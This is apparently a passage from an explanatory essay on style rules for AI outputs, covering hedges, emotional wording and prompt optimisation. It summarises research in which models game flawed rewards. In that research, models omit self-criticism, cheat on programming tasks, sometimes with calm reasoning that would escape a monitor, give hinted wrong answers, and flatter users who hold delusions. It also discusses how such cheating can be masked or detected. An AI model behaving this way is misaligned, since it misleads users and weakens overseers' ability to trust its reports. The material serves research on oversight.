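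But if the model adds "I think" out of politeness, regardless of how likely it is to be right, about 82% of answers will be correct whether or not they include the phrase. Removing it then saves the reader a little time and loses no information. Removing informative hedges also makes no difference to a reader who has learned to skip them.

Before banning a hedge, a developer can check whether it signals lower accuracy by comparing how often answers with and without it are correct. To measure overconfidence, the developer also needs to show readers the same answers in both versions and have them estimate how likely each is to be right. A style rule can also favor more specific wording than "probably", such as "I couldn't confirm the date", which tells the reader what to check.

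Training can remove admissions of doubt even when nobody intended it to. Lamparth and colleagues suspected that their length penalty did this, since it raised a model's expressed confidence while its accuracy fell. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a task with a similar incentive. A model has to connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair is part of a common phrase, then list every reason a pair might be invalid. An AI grader reads the whole response before it judges the pairs, so admitting a weakness can lower the score.

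In one example, the model has to get from "deep" to "nowhere". An honest response uses "down" and says that "down nowhere" isn't a standard phrase. The misaligned response uses "in" and presents both "deep in" and "nowhere in" as standard phrases. It sounds more assured but gives the user less help finding the weak link.

The study's scoring also partly supports people who dislike hedges. It counts self-criticism as honest only if the model doesn't qualify it away, since a model can mention a flaw and then take it back in the same sentence. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing the commentary before the grader sees the response, so that self-criticism wouldn't lower the score but the user would still get it.

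### Emotional wording

Many people dislike it when a chatbot sounds upset or excited, so emotional language is an obvious target for style rules. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations behind such language in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it read the stories back. From these activations they derived a direction for each emotion, similar to the post-training directions described earlier.

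The directions respond to more than emotional words. When researchers raised only the dose of a painkiller that a user mentioned taking, activity along the "afraid" direction increased as the dose became dangerous. This doesn't show that the model feels anything.

The researchers then gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly but could pass by cheating. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. To test whether this activity affected behaviour, they strengthened or weakened particular directions while the model worked. The model cheated more with more "desperate" activity and less with more "calm" activity.

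In a summary with the same title, Anthropic (2026) reports that when the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and filled its text with outbursts like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but some of the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional wording. A supervisor who looked for outbursts would have noticed the first problem and could have missed the second. A rule against capital letters and exclamations would have made the two look alike.

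Anthropic concludes that training a model to suppress emotional expression "may not eliminate the underlying representations" and could teach the model to mask them. It describes this masking as a form of learned deception that might spread to other behaviour. It would prefer models whose text shows emotional states openly, and suggests that developers could also monitor the representations directly for early signs of trouble.

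This is a warning about what such training might do, because the experiments changed the model's activations while it was running and didn't compare models trained with and without a rule against emotional language. Some evidence suggests that training can change the internal activity too. Claude's ordinary post-training reduced activity for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", and increased it for "gloomy" and "reflective". A model might therefore become calmer internally as well as in its text. The text would look calmer either way, so a developer would have to measure the internal activity and the rate of cheating before and after the style training to find out.

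### Putting the behaviour in the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll's study, published in November 2026, takes a different approach to oversight by putting what a model learns into text and leaving its weights unchanged. They used GEPA, which improves a system prompt by trial and error. One model attempts a batch of tasks under the current prompt. A second, more capable model reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the prompt to raise the scores. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a separate set of tasks. Later rewrites start from the prompts that scored best on at least one task.

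The researchers used three tasks whose rewards contained a deliberate flaw:

| Task | What the flawed reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint at a wrong answer | Giving the hinted answer |
| Questions from users about their delusional ideas | Agreeing, but only with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word chains with a request for self-criticism | Leaving out the criticism |

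They also trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on these tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the second task, its chain of thought rarely explained why it corrected some users and agreed with others, whereas GEPA's prompts described the strategy explicitly. Across all three tasks, when a model cheated often, a monitor was more likely to find the cheating described in an optimised prompt than in the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

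The comparison's design somewhat favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose cheats that a model can carry out without reasoning, for which the chain of thought is least informative. Most of the GEPA runs also told the second model to look for such cheats, although even without that instruction, prompts seemed easier to monitor.

The researchers then had another model delete the parts of each prompt that described the cheating. Cheating fell, and scores on what the researchers actually wanted rose. These deletions changed the model's behaviour because the system prompt is one of its causes, whereas deleting a phrase from an answer leaves the causes in place. The deletions were easier than they would be in practice, though, because the researchers had told the editing model which cheat to remove.

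Prompts can't yet replace training. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts. A few prompts also encouraged cheating without describing it.

The method is less useful for habits a model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts could work without an instruction against it. Likewise, a model that already overused em dashes could earn a reward for them even if its prompt didn't mention dashes.
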